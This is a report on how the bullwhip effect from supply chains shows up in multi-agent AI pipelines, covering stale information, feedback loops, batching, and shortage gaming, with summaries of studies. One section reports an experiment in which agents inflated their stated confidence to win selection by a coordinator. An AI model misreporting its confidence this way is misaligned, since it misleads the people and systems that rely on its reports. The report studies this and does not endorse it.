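The further ahead an agent projects, the more it multiplies any error in the estimated growth, just as a longer lead time does for the retailer. More data also helps, as it does for the retailer. If the researcher had supplied ten years of ridership figures and the analyst had fitted a trend to all of them, one wrong digit would have mattered less. But many handoffs involve no projection, such as when an agent copies a figure, translates a paragraph or formats a table, and this cause of the bullwhip effect doesn't apply to them.

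### Acting on old information

Agents also act on information that has gone out of date since they read it. A language model works from its context, the text it has received and produced so far. *CoAgent* (2026) explains that when an agent reads a value from a shared file, it keeps that value in its context and treats it as true for the rest of the task, even after another agent changes the file. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) defines a narrower case, "stale generation", in which a second agent changes the data while the first is still writing its output.

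Developers run into these problems in practice. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collects their reports, which include cases of agents working from different versions of the same state. In one case, the software failed to combine updates from parallel agents, and some of their contributions were missing from the final result.

Fetching the latest data does not always help, because the latest plan may itself be out of date. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a case in which a planner writes a shipping plan and the customer then cancels. A second agent retrieves the newest plan and the newest requirement, and ships the order anyway. The plan is still the latest version because nobody has replaced it, but it is based on a requirement that no longer holds.

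One experiment ran five agents on a Qwen3.5 model through 30 workflows that involved reservations, order fulfilment or software deployment. In each workflow, the experimenters changed a requirement after the planner had finished but before another agent acted. When that agent only fetched the current requirement, it still followed the outdated plan all 30 times. When software also compared the requirement behind the plan with the current one, and requested a new plan if they differed, all 30 workflows ended correctly. Because every run included a deliberate change, the experiment doesn't measure how often such changes occur.

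*STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which something a user had told an assistant was no longer valid. Models that recognised the outdated memory did not always use the updated one, and they had particular trouble when one change made other memories invalid too. A pipeline creates more cases like these, because each agent derives new statements from those it received.

Some evidence points the other way. In an experiment in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents worked on the same shared item in programming tasks, and in one of the two conditions, one agent stopped receiving updates after the fifth step. The work was corrupted in 29.1% of cases with the outdated agent and 40.6% without it, although the researchers had expected the outdated agent to do damage. Agents that had all read the same intermediate state proposed redundant fixes for the same step, while the outdated agent worked on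 something else. This arrangement is unusual, and the S-Bus system is meant to avoid it, so the result is weak evidence about shared data in general. It does suggest that agents with identical fresh information can react identically, and that this can do harm.

Stale information alone is not a bullwhip effect. If an agent ships a cancelled order because its data is out of date, the result is one wrong shipment. The damage can grow if later agents base their decisions on that shipment, or if its consequences feed back to the start of the pipeline.

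### Loops among agents

*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) compares a pipeline with and without such a return path. It simulates five AI tools in a primary care practice (scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals) on 1,000 synthetic patients. It measures a "cascade amplification factor", which is 1 when the tools' separate errors simply add up.

| Tools | Factor | Interval |
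|---|---|---|
| Documentation and coding only | 0.503 | 0.458 to 0.540 |
| All five, no feedback | 1.009 | 0.925 to 1.099 |
| All five, referrals feed back into scheduling | 2.245 | 2.032 to 2.486 |

Errors from documentation and coding partly cancelled out. Five tools in a row produced almost exactly the error expected from stages with a gain of 1. Only the loop produced more error in total than its parts did separately.

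A loop can do this when part of every error returns to the start and goes round again. If the share that returns is f, the total error is 1 + f + f² + …, or 1/(1 − f), times the original. A share of 55% gives 2.2, close to the simulated result. A share of 90% would give 10, and at 100% the total would grow without limit.

The figure of 2.245 therefore depends heavily on how strongly the simulation connects referrals to scheduling. The simulation ran no AI tools and took its error rates from published studies, including 28% for triage. The comparison between the second and third rows is more informative than the figure itself, because the loop alone more than doubled the total error. The paper's advice to "govern the loop, not the tool" goes too far, since halving every tool's errors in the calculation above also halves the total.

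Long and colleagues observed a feedback loop in a beer game played by language models. Small differences in early orders changed the stock, backlogs and deliveries that agents faced later, and the orders in otherwise identical runs drifted further apart over the weeks.

The loop in the medical simulation returns errors to the start and adds to them. Loops that correct errors are usually welcome, but they are also the kind that can oscillate. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) studies this with agents that discuss a claim while a verifier corrects them. The limit given earlier on the strength of a delayed correction comes from this paper, which also tests the limit on six language models.

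Three agents estimated a number over 22 rounds. A program that knew the true value calculated a correction from either their current estimates or those from five rounds earlier, and the agents had instructions to follow it. The correction was half of the error, which is safe without a lag but far too strong with a lag of five rounds. With the lag, the estimates swung from one side of the true value to the other in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 4% without it.

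These agents were told to follow the correction, so the experiment shows that language models can follow a delayed correction closely enough to overshoot, but not that ordinary fact-checking works this way. Itkin's second study was closer to ordinary fact-checking. It used 400 factual questions, three agents, four additional participants that always gave wrong answers, and a verifier that saw either the current answers or those from five rounds earlier. The result was inconclusive because the agents declined to answer so often that the delay could have made their accuracy either more or less stable. The share of wrong answers fell only slightly on one set of questions, from 11.8% without the delay to 11.1% with it, and stayed at 7.8% on the other.

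This may be partly because facts leave less room for overshooting than numbers do. Agents can correct a high estimate so far that it becomes too low, but they can't correct a factual answer past the right one. They could still alternate between right and wrong answers if something keeps pushing them towards the wrong one, as the four participants did here.

Delay can also change agents' incentives. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had pairs of agents play a continuous prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 and saw each other's moves after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds. Cooperation was most common without a delay, when retaliation came at once, and fell sharply at 5 and 10 seconds. One agent took the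 lack of retaliation as patience and chose to exploit it, though the other agent's response may not have arrived yet.

With delays of 15 and 20 seconds, cooperation partly recovered. The researchers attribute this to slow retaliation, which makes long chains of revenge less likely, and a simple probabilistic model reproduced the pattern. The experiment's design may also have contributed. Each trial lasted 60 seconds, and the agents saw only the last 15 seconds of history. With a 20-second delay, an agent that exploited its opponent had to wait at least 40 seconds to see the response. That left barely enough time for one round of revenge, and by then the original offence was no longer in the history. The same delay might have produced more conflict in a longer trial.

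## Ordering and sending work in batches

A company can amplify swings in demand without making any forecast. If a shop sells about 12 cases a week and orders every second week, its supplier receives weekly orders of roughly 24, 0, 24 and 0 cases, even though the shop orders exactly what its customers bought.

Companies order this way because every order has a fixed cost, whatever its size. In the 1990s, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, Procter & Gamble spent $35 to $75 processing each invoice to its customers. General Electric cut the cost of a purchase order from $50 to $5 by ordering electronically. But cheaper paperwork makes little difference if companies still need to fill a truck. A full truck costs much less per case than a partly filled one, and for most products it can hold a month's supply or more.

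Monthly and quarterly schedules also create batches. Many manufacturers run their materials planning software once a month and send all their purchase orders then. Salespeople with quarterly targets press customers to sign before the quarter ends.

### How much batching adds

Suppose demand is independent across periods, with mean μ and variance σ² in each, and the shop orders every m periods. The shop has a 1/m chance of ordering in a randomly chosen period. Each order covers m periods of demand, so it has mean mμ and variance mσ². In all other periods the order is zero.

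The average order is (1/m) × mμ = μ, the same as average demand. The average of the squared order is (1/m) × (mσ² + m²μ²) = σ² + mμ². Subtracting the square of the average gives

variance of orders = σ² + (m − 1)μ²

If weekly demand has a mean of 12 and a variance of 4, ordering every second week gives weekly orders a variance of 4 + 144 = 148, or 37 times that of demand. Ordering every four weeks raises it to 436, or 109 times that of demand.

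These ratios are high mainly because customer demand is so steady. If its standard deviation were 12 instead of 2, ordering every second week would only double the variance.

Batching also builds up along a chain differently from forecasting, where the ratios multiply. A wholesaler who orders every second week, straight after the shop, repeats the shop's orders and adds no amplification. If the wholesaler orders every four weeks instead, its orders have a variance of 436, the same as if the shop had ordered weekly. When the cycles fit into one another like this, the variance depends only on the longest cycle.

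Regular batches need not mislead the supplier, either, because averaging the shop's orders over an even number of weeks gives the right figure for demand. But the supplier still needs enough stock, staff and trucks for the weeks when the orders come.

If a supplier has many customers, their timing matters more than the size of their batches. Lee and colleagues compare three patterns. Here they are for ten shops like the one above, each ordering every second week:

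| Timing | Variance of combined orders | Ratio to demand | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same week | 14,440 | 361 | 100% |
| Each at random | 1,480 | 37 | 32% |
| Five each week | 40 | 1 | 5% |

If shops stagger their orders evenly, the bullwhip effect disappears, even though every shop still orders in batches. With eleven shops, six ordering in one week and five in the next, the ratio would be 4.3. But Lee and colleagues point out that synchronised ordering is common in practice, and some manufacturers receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. P&G countered this by reserving delivery slots for its customers, such as the first and third Tuesday of the month. It also let customers fill a truck with a mixture of products, so that they could order each product more often without paying for empty space.

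Ma and Huo (2025) argue in *A Critical Note on "Information Distortion in a Supply Chain"* that these ratios are implausible. For two synchronised shops with a mean demand of 10 and a variance of 1, the formula gives a ratio of 201, while empirical studies typically report single-digit ratios. They propose measuring variance from one order cycle to the next, which leaves out the periods without orders. They conclude that batching does not necessarily amplify demand, even if demand is independent from period to period.

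That conclusion doesn't follow from their formula. The sum of m independent demands has m times the variance of one, so in the long run their measure gives a ratio of m, which is always above 1. The supplier also has to cope with the weeks when no order arrives. The empirical figures are probably low instead because few products sell as steadily as the one in the example, and because studies often add up orders over periods long enough to hide the batches. *Bullwhip Effect Measurement and Its Implications* (Chen and Lee, 2012) shows that the resulting ratio can be useless for judging a supply chain's costs.

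### Price promotions

A temporary discount has a similar effect, because buyers order ahead while the price is low and then use up their stock. Lee and colleagues show that when the price alternates between high and low, the retailer's best policy is to aim for a higher stock level during the low-price periods.

In the paper's illustration, the targets are 100 and 30 units. Customers buy exactly 20 units a week, and the supplier offers the low price in weeks 0 and 9. After stocking up in week 0, the retailer orders nothing for three weeks, then 10 units in week 4, 20 in each of weeks 5 to 8, and 90 in week 9. Because customer demand is constant, the supplier's pricing causes the entire swing in orders.

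This kind of advance purchase is known as forward buying. According to estimates cited in MIT Sloan Management Review, it once accounted for 80% of transactions between manufacturers and distributors in the American grocery trade, and for $75 billion to $100 billion of inventory. It can also mislead investors. Quarterly sales at the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb grew 5% instead of the expected 13%, reportedly because distributors were still using up what they had bought in an earlier promotion. The company's share price fell from $74 to $67.

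The simplest remedy is to stop the promotions. P&G cut its list prices by 12% to 24% and offered far fewer special deals. In 1994 it reported its highest profit margins in 21 years, though other changes may have contributed. Lee and colleagues also suggest a way to keep the discount, in which the buyer commits to a large quantity at the low price and the manufacturer delivers it in equal parts over the following months.

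### The MANGO Arena experiment

AI agents can order in batches without any of these reasons. Amar (2026) tested this in *MANGO Arena*, a simulated supply chain adapted from a classroom game, in which language models run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and the factory's supplier. Customers want about 12 units per period, give or take three. An order normally takes three periods to arrive, and a company loses any sale it can't fill at once. Storage costs $1 per unit per period, no order may exceed 60 units, and there is no fee for placing an order.

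Amar tested three small models at a low reasoning setting: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. All four companies in a game used the same model. Each decision was a separate request containing the rules, the company's own situation, its last six periods and a public message board. The agents aimed to maximise their company's cash plus the value of its goods, and a company that filled less than 90% of its orders was disqualified.

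For comparison, Amar ran the same games with two scripted rules. "Pass-through" orders exactly what the customer ordered. "Base-stock" is an order-up-to policy that forecasts with exponential smoothing and keeps a safety stock of 12 units.

Each model and rule played six games of 12 periods. The games used three sequences of customer demand, each played once normally and once with a fire that destroyed the supplier's stock and halted its production in periods 5 to 7. The table gives the average variance of each company's orders relative to customer demand, and the share of all decisions that ordered nothing:

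| Agents | Fire | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier | Zero orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | No | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0% |
| Pass-through | Yes | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 6% |
| Base-stock | No | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 | 17% |
| Base-stock | Yes | 7.1 | 40.6 | 101.0 | 119.8 | 17% |
| DeepSeek | No | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 | 47% |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 24.7 | 73.8 | 154.3 | 178.9 | 39% |
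| GLM | No | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 | 15% |
| GLM | Yes | 8.0 | 8.4 | 54.4 | 110.1 | 19% |
| Luna | No | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 | 60% |
| Luna | Yes | 12.1 | 38.5 | 99.4 | 85.4 | 52% |

All three models amplified demand at every stage, though this wasn't necessary to serve customers. Pass-through served every customer, even during the fire, with almost no amplification outside the supplier's own production. The models filled at least 94% of customer demand in every game, but the chain as a whole scored lower than under the scripted rules in five of the six combinations of model and condition.

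Amar attributes the amplification largely to batching. A typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. These orders have a variance of about 91, of which 87% comes from whether the retailer ordered at all and the rest from differences in size among the seven actual orders. The agents often explained that their stock and incoming deliveries should cover demand, so they seem to have tracked both but waited until stock ran low before ordering again. Waiting makes sense when each order has a fixed cost, but there was no such cost here.

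The share of zero orders is weaker evidence of batching than it looks, because it combines all four companies. A distributor who receives no order from the retailer may pass the zero on. Base-stock has no batching rule, yet it ordered nothing 17% of the time because it stops ordering when its target falls. GLM's share was about the same, so batching may not explain much of its amplification. Luna's results without the fire fit the batching explanation best. The ratio was already 12.7 at the retailer and only 13.1 at the supplier, as expected if the later companies mostly repeated the retailer's batches.

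The agents had plenty of chances to coordinate. Depending on the model, a keyword search classed 170 to 207 of their 288 messages as sharing information, mostly about their orders, stock and forecasts. The search found no proposals for secret payments. The software blocked only nine orders across the three models, nearly all because the company couldn't afford them.

### Failed requests and reruns

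In Amar's first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests and eight of Luna's returned no usable answer. DeepSeek had reached its output limit before finishing an answer, and Luna had hit a limit of 20 requests per minute. The software recorded each failure as an order for zero units and as a broken rule, which inflated both the bullwhip ratio and the number of violations.

Amar raised the output limit, slowed the requests and ran both models again. The table above uses this second round, in which seven DeepSeek requests and one Luna request still failed. Even if all seven were in the same condition, they would account for only about five percentage points of DeepSeek's share of zero orders there.

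The second round also exposed a bigger problem. None of Luna's games with the fire had a failed request in either round, and the prompts, settings and customer demand were the same, but the ratios differed widely:

| Demand sequence | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0, then 13.6 | 10.5, then 65.2 | 88.6, then 132.6 | 8.0, then 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.3, then 8.5 | 5.9, then 36.6 | 6.9, then 113.4 | 6.6, then 94.2 |
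| 3 | 14.2, then 14.3 | 14.2, then 13.7 | 83.1, then 52.2 | 94.2, then 28.0 |

The largest change was a factor of 17, at the supplier in the first sequence. In the second round, the fire appeared to raise the factory's ratio about sixfold, from 17.1 to 99.4. In the first round it made almost no difference, although failed requests affected some of the games without a fire. Amar suggests that the chain amplifies small differences in early decisions, as Long and colleagues observed in their beer game.

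Three demand sequences and 12 periods are therefore far too few to measure how a particular model responds to a fire. The retailer's figures are more reliable, since they changed by at most 35% between rounds. In both rounds, DeepSeek and Luna amplified more than pass-through did at every stage, and DeepSeek also amplified more than base-stock did. Amar ran GLM only once. Larger models, or the same ones with more reasoning, might order more smoothly.

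### Batches of tasks

Agents often pass on documents or subtasks in batches too, even though they have no trucks to fill. Suppose one agent extracts data from 12,000 invoices a day and another can check 500 an hour. If the first agent sends its results steadily around the clock, the checker keeps up. If it sends everything at midnight, the last invoice waits 24 hours and the average one waits 12. Batching makes the checker's load far more variable without changing any figure on the invoices.

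Scheduled runs create such bursts when many people choose the same time. Dependabot, a tool from the code-hosting company GitHub, automatically updates the outside software that a project relies on. By default, it used to start at 5 a.m. UTC for everyone. According to GitHub's *Dependabot now schedules version updates uniformly* (2021), this caused spikes that slowed all users, so GitHub gave each project a random time instead.

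Some tools for AI agents now spread out start times in a similar way. GitHub's *Fuzzy Schedule Time Syntax Specification*, a draft standard for scheduled agent workflows, notes that developers tend to pick midnight or the full hour. It calculates a start time from each workflow's name, which spreads the workflows out but keeps each one's time the same from day to day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delays most recurring tasks in its coding agent by up to half the interval between runs, capped at 30 minutes. In the ten-shop example, spreading orders at random lowered the ratio from 361 to 37, while deliberately staggering them lowered it to 1.

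GitHub's *Run start delays in Actions* (2026) measures one burst. On 20 January 2026, a change in the pattern of scheduled jobs overloaded a shared part of GitHub's automation service. At the peak, the overload affected about 23% of runs, with an average delay of 11 minutes. The company's AI coding agent had similar delays. All the jobs finished successfully, so the problem was purely a burst of load.

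Developers can also save money by batching. Anthropic's *Batch processing* offers half price for requests that can wait up to 24 hours, allows up to 100,000 requests per batch, and reports that most batches finish within an hour. OpenAI's *Batch API* has the same discount and time limit, with up to 50,000 requests per batch. OpenAI's *Flex processing* charges batch prices for individual requests, but responses are slower and the service is occasionally unavailable.

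These discounts reward customers for waiting, unlike a grocery promotion, which rewards buying early. That presumably lets the provider smooth its own load by moving work to quieter hours, though the results may then reach the customer's next agent all at once.

Anthropic processes each request in a batch independently, so when each invoice has its own request, a mistake about one can't affect the answer about another. If an agent instead puts 50 invoices into a single prompt, a mistake about one can affect the answers about the rest, because the model processes them together.

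A burst of requests can still lead to wrong content if the next agent handles the results carelessly. OpenAI puts requests that ran out of time in a separate error file, so an agent that adds up only the successful results will report a total that is too low. Neither company guarantees that results come back in the order the requests were sent, so an agent that matches them by position may attach one customer's data to another customer. In MANGO Arena, Luna's requests failed because there were too many in a minute, and the failures turned into orders for zero units that no agent had decided to place.

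## Asking for more than is needed when supply is short

Batching and promotions mainly change when companies order, whereas an expected shortage gives them a reason to order more than they want. Lee and colleagues call this the rationing game. It has three premises: buyers expect that supply may fall short, the supplier will then divide what it has in proportion to the orders, and buyers can cancel or return the surplus at little cost. A buyer who orders only what it needs will lose out to those who exaggerate, so every buyer exaggerates. The retailers Mitchell described in 1923 were doing this, which is now called shortage gaming.

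Suppose a supplier has 100 units, which it divides in proportion to orders, and two shops need 60 each. If both order 60, each receives 50. If the first shop orders 90 instead, it gets 90/150 of the supply, or the 60 units it needs, and the second shop gets 40. The second shop can get back to 60 by ordering 135, but then the first must order 202.5 to get 60 again. Each order is 1.5 times the one before, with no natural limit.

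The growth in orders does end if surplus goods cost something. Suppose there is an even chance of a shortage, and the shops must order before they know whether there will be one and keep whatever arrives. A missing unit costs them four times as much as a surplus one. If one shop orders x and the other y, the first receives 100x/(x + y) units in a shortage, so ordering one more unit brings it about 100y/(x + y)² extra units.

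When both shops order 60, adding one unit to an order brings in 0.42 more units in a shortage. That gain is worth 1.67 times the cost of the surplus unit the shop is stuck with if supply is ample, so both order more. They stop at 100 each, where an extra unit ordered brings in only 0.25 units and the gain equals the cost. If a missing unit cost 40 times as much as a surplus one, they would stop at 1,000 each. If cancelling were free, they would keep raising their orders without limit. The larger orders don't help either shop, since each still receives 50 units in a shortage.

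The supplier now has orders for 200 units from shops that need 120. If it can ship only 100, it concludes that it is 100 units short, when the true gap is 20. If it then doubles its capacity to 200 units, 80 units of that capacity will stand idle. If the supplier can instead fill every order, each shop has 40 units left over and orders only 20 next time. Orders then fall from 200 to 40, although the shops' customers wanted 120 in both periods.

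### Rules for dividing scarce supply

A supplier can remove the incentive to over-order by using uniform allocation, in which it offers every shop an equal share of its stock and divides whatever some shops don't want among the rest. If it has 100 units and two shops order 30 and 90, they receive 30 and 70. The larger shop wouldn't get more by ordering 900, and the smaller one would only get units it doesn't need by ordering more.

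*An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) shows that retailers order exactly what they want under uniform allocation. Under proportional allocation or linear allocation, which cuts every order by the same number of units, there may be no equilibrium, meaning no set of orders that every retailer would stick to given what the others order. A retailer can then justify any order above its real need.

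However, a rule that makes retailers order truthfully can still divide stock poorly. Uniform allocation, for example, can give 50 units each to a shop that needs 51 and a shop that needs 150. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, prove that no rule that makes retailers truthful also maximises their total profit. Switching to a truthful rule can lower profits for the supplier and even for the retailers. One reason may be that inflated orders sometimes lead the supplier to build more capacity.

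Liu (2012) found that uniform allocation can also fail to prevent inflated orders if the retailers compete for the same customers. Suppose a supplier has 100 units, one shop needs 40, and its rival needs 70. If the first shop orders 50, the rival receives 50 instead of 60, and some of the customers the rival can't supply may come to the first shop.

People don't always order as the theory predicts. In an experiment described by the Spanish logistics centre ZLC, participants ordered their true demand 45% of the time under the uniform rule and less than 10% of the time under the proportional and linear rules. More than half of the orders under the uniform rule were untruthful even though misreporting gained nothing, so an inflated order doesn't prove that the buyer is being strategic.

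A supplier can also allocate stock by past sales. In the 1990s most car makers used turn-and-earn, in which a dealer earns the right to a future car by selling one now. Lee and colleagues suggested this as a remedy for the bullwhip effect. Cachon and Lariviere's *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, also from 1999, examines its side effects in a model with two periods and two dealers in different regions. Demand is low in the first period and may be high in the second. The dealer with higher first-period sales has a number of cars equal to the difference reserved for it, and the two split the rest equally. If the manufacturer can build 100 cars and the dealers sold 50 and 40, they can claim 55 and 45.

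Turn-and-earn moves the gaming from orders to sales. The two dealers order truthfully in the second period, but in the first, each tries to outsell the other by selling more cars than is profitable. Since both do it, neither gets ahead and both earn less. The manufacturer gains because less of its capacity stands idle. According to the model, the chain as a whole probably benefits if capacity is slightly tight and loses if it is very tight.

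### A run on the warehouse

For a long time there was little evidence that real companies game shortages by ordering more than they need. Managers at Hewlett-Packard and IBM suspected it but could not tell inflated orders from real demand, and a study of a Spanish supermarket concluded that gaming was unlikely to matter there. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) reviews these cases, then presents what it calls the first hard evidence of gaming.

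One study covered 73 stores of a Chinese supermarket chain over 1,370 days. The stores order from one distribution centre and can see how much stock it has. The centre filled 95% of orders in normal times, but only 36% when its stock was in the lowest tenth of its usual range. On any given day, a store had a 9.6% chance of ordering a product in normal times and a 12.8% chance when the centre's stock was that low.

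The increase remained after the researchers accounted for sales and prices before, during and after the day of the order. It was also larger for products that the centre often failed to deliver. The managers of two stores confirmed in interviews that their staff order early when the centre runs low, which they considered part of the job.

These stores did want the amounts they ordered. The centre fills orders first come, first served, and almost always completely or not at all, so a store that asks for two weeks' supply can expect to get it. Bray and colleagues compare the result to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money while there is still some left. The stores suffer as a group, because goods that the centre could have sent to whichever store needed them now sit in the wrong one.

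Bray and colleagues then simulated how the stores would order if they could not see the centre's stock. Compared with this simulation, the runs raised the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%, depending on the measure. These figures use standard deviations; the equivalent increase in the variance ratio is about 13% to 43%. The increase is largest for the stores' combined orders, because the stores all react to the same stock level and their orders don't cancel out. But most of the bullwhip effect in this chain came from batching.

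The proposed remedy is to hide the centre's stock from the stores. This would probably help less in practice than in the simulation, which assumes that stores always expect the same chance of delivery. Half of the shortages lasted at least five days, so real stores would soon notice that their orders were going unfilled.

### Exaggeration, precaution and panic

A shop that needs 60 units may order 90 for different reasons. If it is exaggerating strategically, it hopes to receive 60 and doesn't want all 90. If it is taking precautions, it wants all 90 because it expects empty shelves next week and has weighed that risk against the cost of storage. If it is panicking, it also wants all 90, but the risk doesn't justify buying that many.

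Strategic exaggeration helps a buyer only if the buyer has rivals and the supplier's allocation rule favors large orders. Precaution can make sense even for a buyer with no rivals, although rivals make it more urgent, as they did for the Chinese stores. Panic can occur without rivals or such a rule.

The motives for over-ordering are hard to separate in real shortages because they can all produce the same order. UT Austin News' *Consumers Aren't the Only Ones Who Need to Ration* (2020) describes how consumers hoarded toilet paper and canned food at the start of the pandemic, and wholesalers and distributors overbought as well. A wholesaler may have acted out of fear, sensibly prepared for more hoarding, or padded its order because it expected the producer to cut it.

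### Alerts about drug shortages

AI agents also stock up when they hear of a possible shortage. In *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), language models play the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the manufacturers of a drug, and a single consortium that buys the drug for healthcare providers. The simulation runs in quarters of a year. Manufacturers sometimes lose part of their capacity, and the others must decide whether to expand. The buyer sees the total supply it receives and the FDA's announcements, but not what has happened at any factory.

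The researchers compared two policies in scenarios based on 40 real shortages. When the FDA agent announced only confirmed shortages, the buyer's stockpiling averaged 7.7%, presumably of patient demand. When the FDA agent also warned of possible shortages, the average rose to 16.9%. Total supply hardly changed, because the manufacturers were unsure about future demand and did not invest.

Some of this stockpiling was probably sensible, because storing an unused unit for a quarter costs the buyer 0.1, while failing to supply a patient costs 1.1. But the simulation calculates a shortage as orders minus supply, so an order for the stockpile can count as a shortage even if every patient gets the drug. The FDA agent sees this figure, much as the supplier of the two shops saw 100 units of unmet demand, and could respond with more alerts.

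The experiment doesn't show that regulators should withhold announcements. In a separate set of 11 cases, simulated shortages ended 4.5% later than the real ones with announcements and 19.1% later without them. Without announcements, the buyer still stockpiled once deliveries fell short, and manufacturers became more reluctant to expand. The result on early warnings is also less reliable than this one, because the simulation fitted those 40 cases poorly. With GPT-4o, the simulated shortages in those cases ended about a third sooner than the real ones.

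### A typhoon warning

Judging whether the drug buyer overreacted is hard without knowing how much stock the risk justified. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) calculated the justified amount in advance for their own simulated supply chain. Their version of the beer game has a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory with unlimited capacity, with a port between the factory and the importer. Customers buy four units a day on average, and an order normally takes four days to arrive. A single model runs all four companies as separate agents, each told to minimise the cost of the whole chain.

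On day 11, every agent receives a warning that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update changes the probability to 70% or 30%. On day 16, the port authority announces whether the port will close. If it closes, nothing passes through it from day 17 to day 19. For comparison, the researchers ran each chain without the warnings, with the port just as likely to close.

A three-day closure holds up about 12 units on their way to the importer. A simple response is to raise the importer's target stock by the expected loss, which is 6 units at a probability of 50% and 8.4 at 70%. When the update pointed towards a closure, an order-up-to chain that followed this rule placed orders for 14 extra units from day 11 to day 15, counting those the factory placed to keep up with the importer. The reaction index is a chain's extra orders divided by these 14 units:

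| Model | Reaction index | Extra units ordered by retailer and wholesaler | Cost added by warnings, per run | Demand sequences with higher cost | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.89 | 1.7 | 17.0 | 5 of 10 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.84 | 7.7 | 26.3 | 7 of 10 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.36 | 12.4 | 169.4 | 10 of 10 | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.34 | 15.7 | 61.9 | 10 of 10 | 0.002 |

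The warnings raised the average cost of all four chains, but only the increases for Sonnet and Opus were statistically significant. Compared with each chain's cost in normal weather, the increase was just under 3% for Terra and about 16% for Sonnet. On average, no chain gained from the warnings, even when the port did close.

The agents had little to gain. The best scripted response, a buffer of half the expected loss at the importer, saved only 6.3 per run over 1,000 demand sequences. A buffer of the full expected loss roughly broke even.

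They had more to lose, particularly because the retailer and the wholesaler stocked up too. The port doesn't supply these two companies directly, and they can keep receiving goods during a closure as long as the importer has stock. When Joo and colleagues gave all four companies in the scripted chain a buffer equal to the full expected loss, the cost rose by 62.8 because the retailer and the wholesaler drained the importer's stock before the port closed.

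Something similar happened in the Sonnet chain when the port closed after a 70% warning. Its wholesaler ordered more than usual before and during the closure, and the importer's backlog tripled. The chain placed 73% of its extra orders after day 12, the last day the importer could order goods and receive them before the closure. Sonnet's agents also took little account of goods already on order.

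A Sonnet retailer wrote that one of its orders was meant "to build a small buffer". But when each of four companies added a small buffer on each of five days, the total came to 33 units.

The warnings led to overstocking more than to a bullwhip effect. In normal weather, orders in all four chains varied less than customer demand at every stage. When the port closed after a 70% warning, only Sonnet's importer and factory among the AI chains had orders that varied more than customer demand, with ratios of 1.47 and 1.43. The scripted chain's importer reached 1.38.

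### Do agents exaggerate strategically?

Neither the typhoon experiment by Joo and colleagues nor ShortageSim meets the conditions for shortage gaming, although Joo and colleagues note that their chains' competition for stock resembles it. ShortageSim has only one buyer, so it has no rival whose share it could take. In the typhoon experiment, each company has one customer, the factory never runs out of capacity, and the agents share a goal and cannot cancel orders. Asking for 90 units in the hope of getting 60 would therefore make no sense. Precaution better explains the extra orders, but in three of the four typhoon chains the agents took more precaution than the risk justified.

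Other experiments show that agents do exaggerate when they benefit from it. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six agents state how confident they were in their contributions, and a coordinator selected the top two. When the agents' payoff depended on selection, their stated confidence was on average 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they were just asked again. As a result, 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection.

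Penalising inaccurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so overstating confidence by 0.05 is barely penalised, while an agent that barely crosses the cutoff still gets the full benefit of selection. In a further test, software showed the agents the expected payoff of each possible answer. With the penalty alone, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. When the payment rule also cancelled the benefit of selection, 2.1% did.

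Agents gain less from misstating what they want when the rules are complicated. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents stated their preferences among possible partners. Those that misstated their preferences often got better partners under a simple matching rule that rewards misstatement, but often ended up worse off under a more complex rule.

However, none of these agents inflated a quantity. A direct test of shortage gaming would give several agents one supplier with limited stock and change only the rule for dividing that stock. If the agents expected the same shortage under both rules but ordered more under proportional than under uniform allocation, the extra ordering would be strategic.

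### Competing for computing capacity

Agents already compete for the scarce computing capacity they run on. Providers limit how many requests a customer can make per minute and how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) it can use. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) explains that customers can pay for reserved or dedicated capacity, but those on standard service share capacity and get slower responses when the load is high.

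Whether agents gain by exaggerating their needs depends on how the capacity is divided. Suppose a coordinating program has 100,000 tokens for two agents that need 60,000 each. If it divides them in proportion to the agents' requests, and the agents lose nothing by leaving tokens unused, they have the same reason to exaggerate as the two shops. If each agent has a fixed limit, an agent gains nothing by asking for more. The type of limit also affects whether agents can hoard. An agent can save part of a budget that covers a whole task, but if its requests are limited per minute, it can't carry unused ones over to the next minute.

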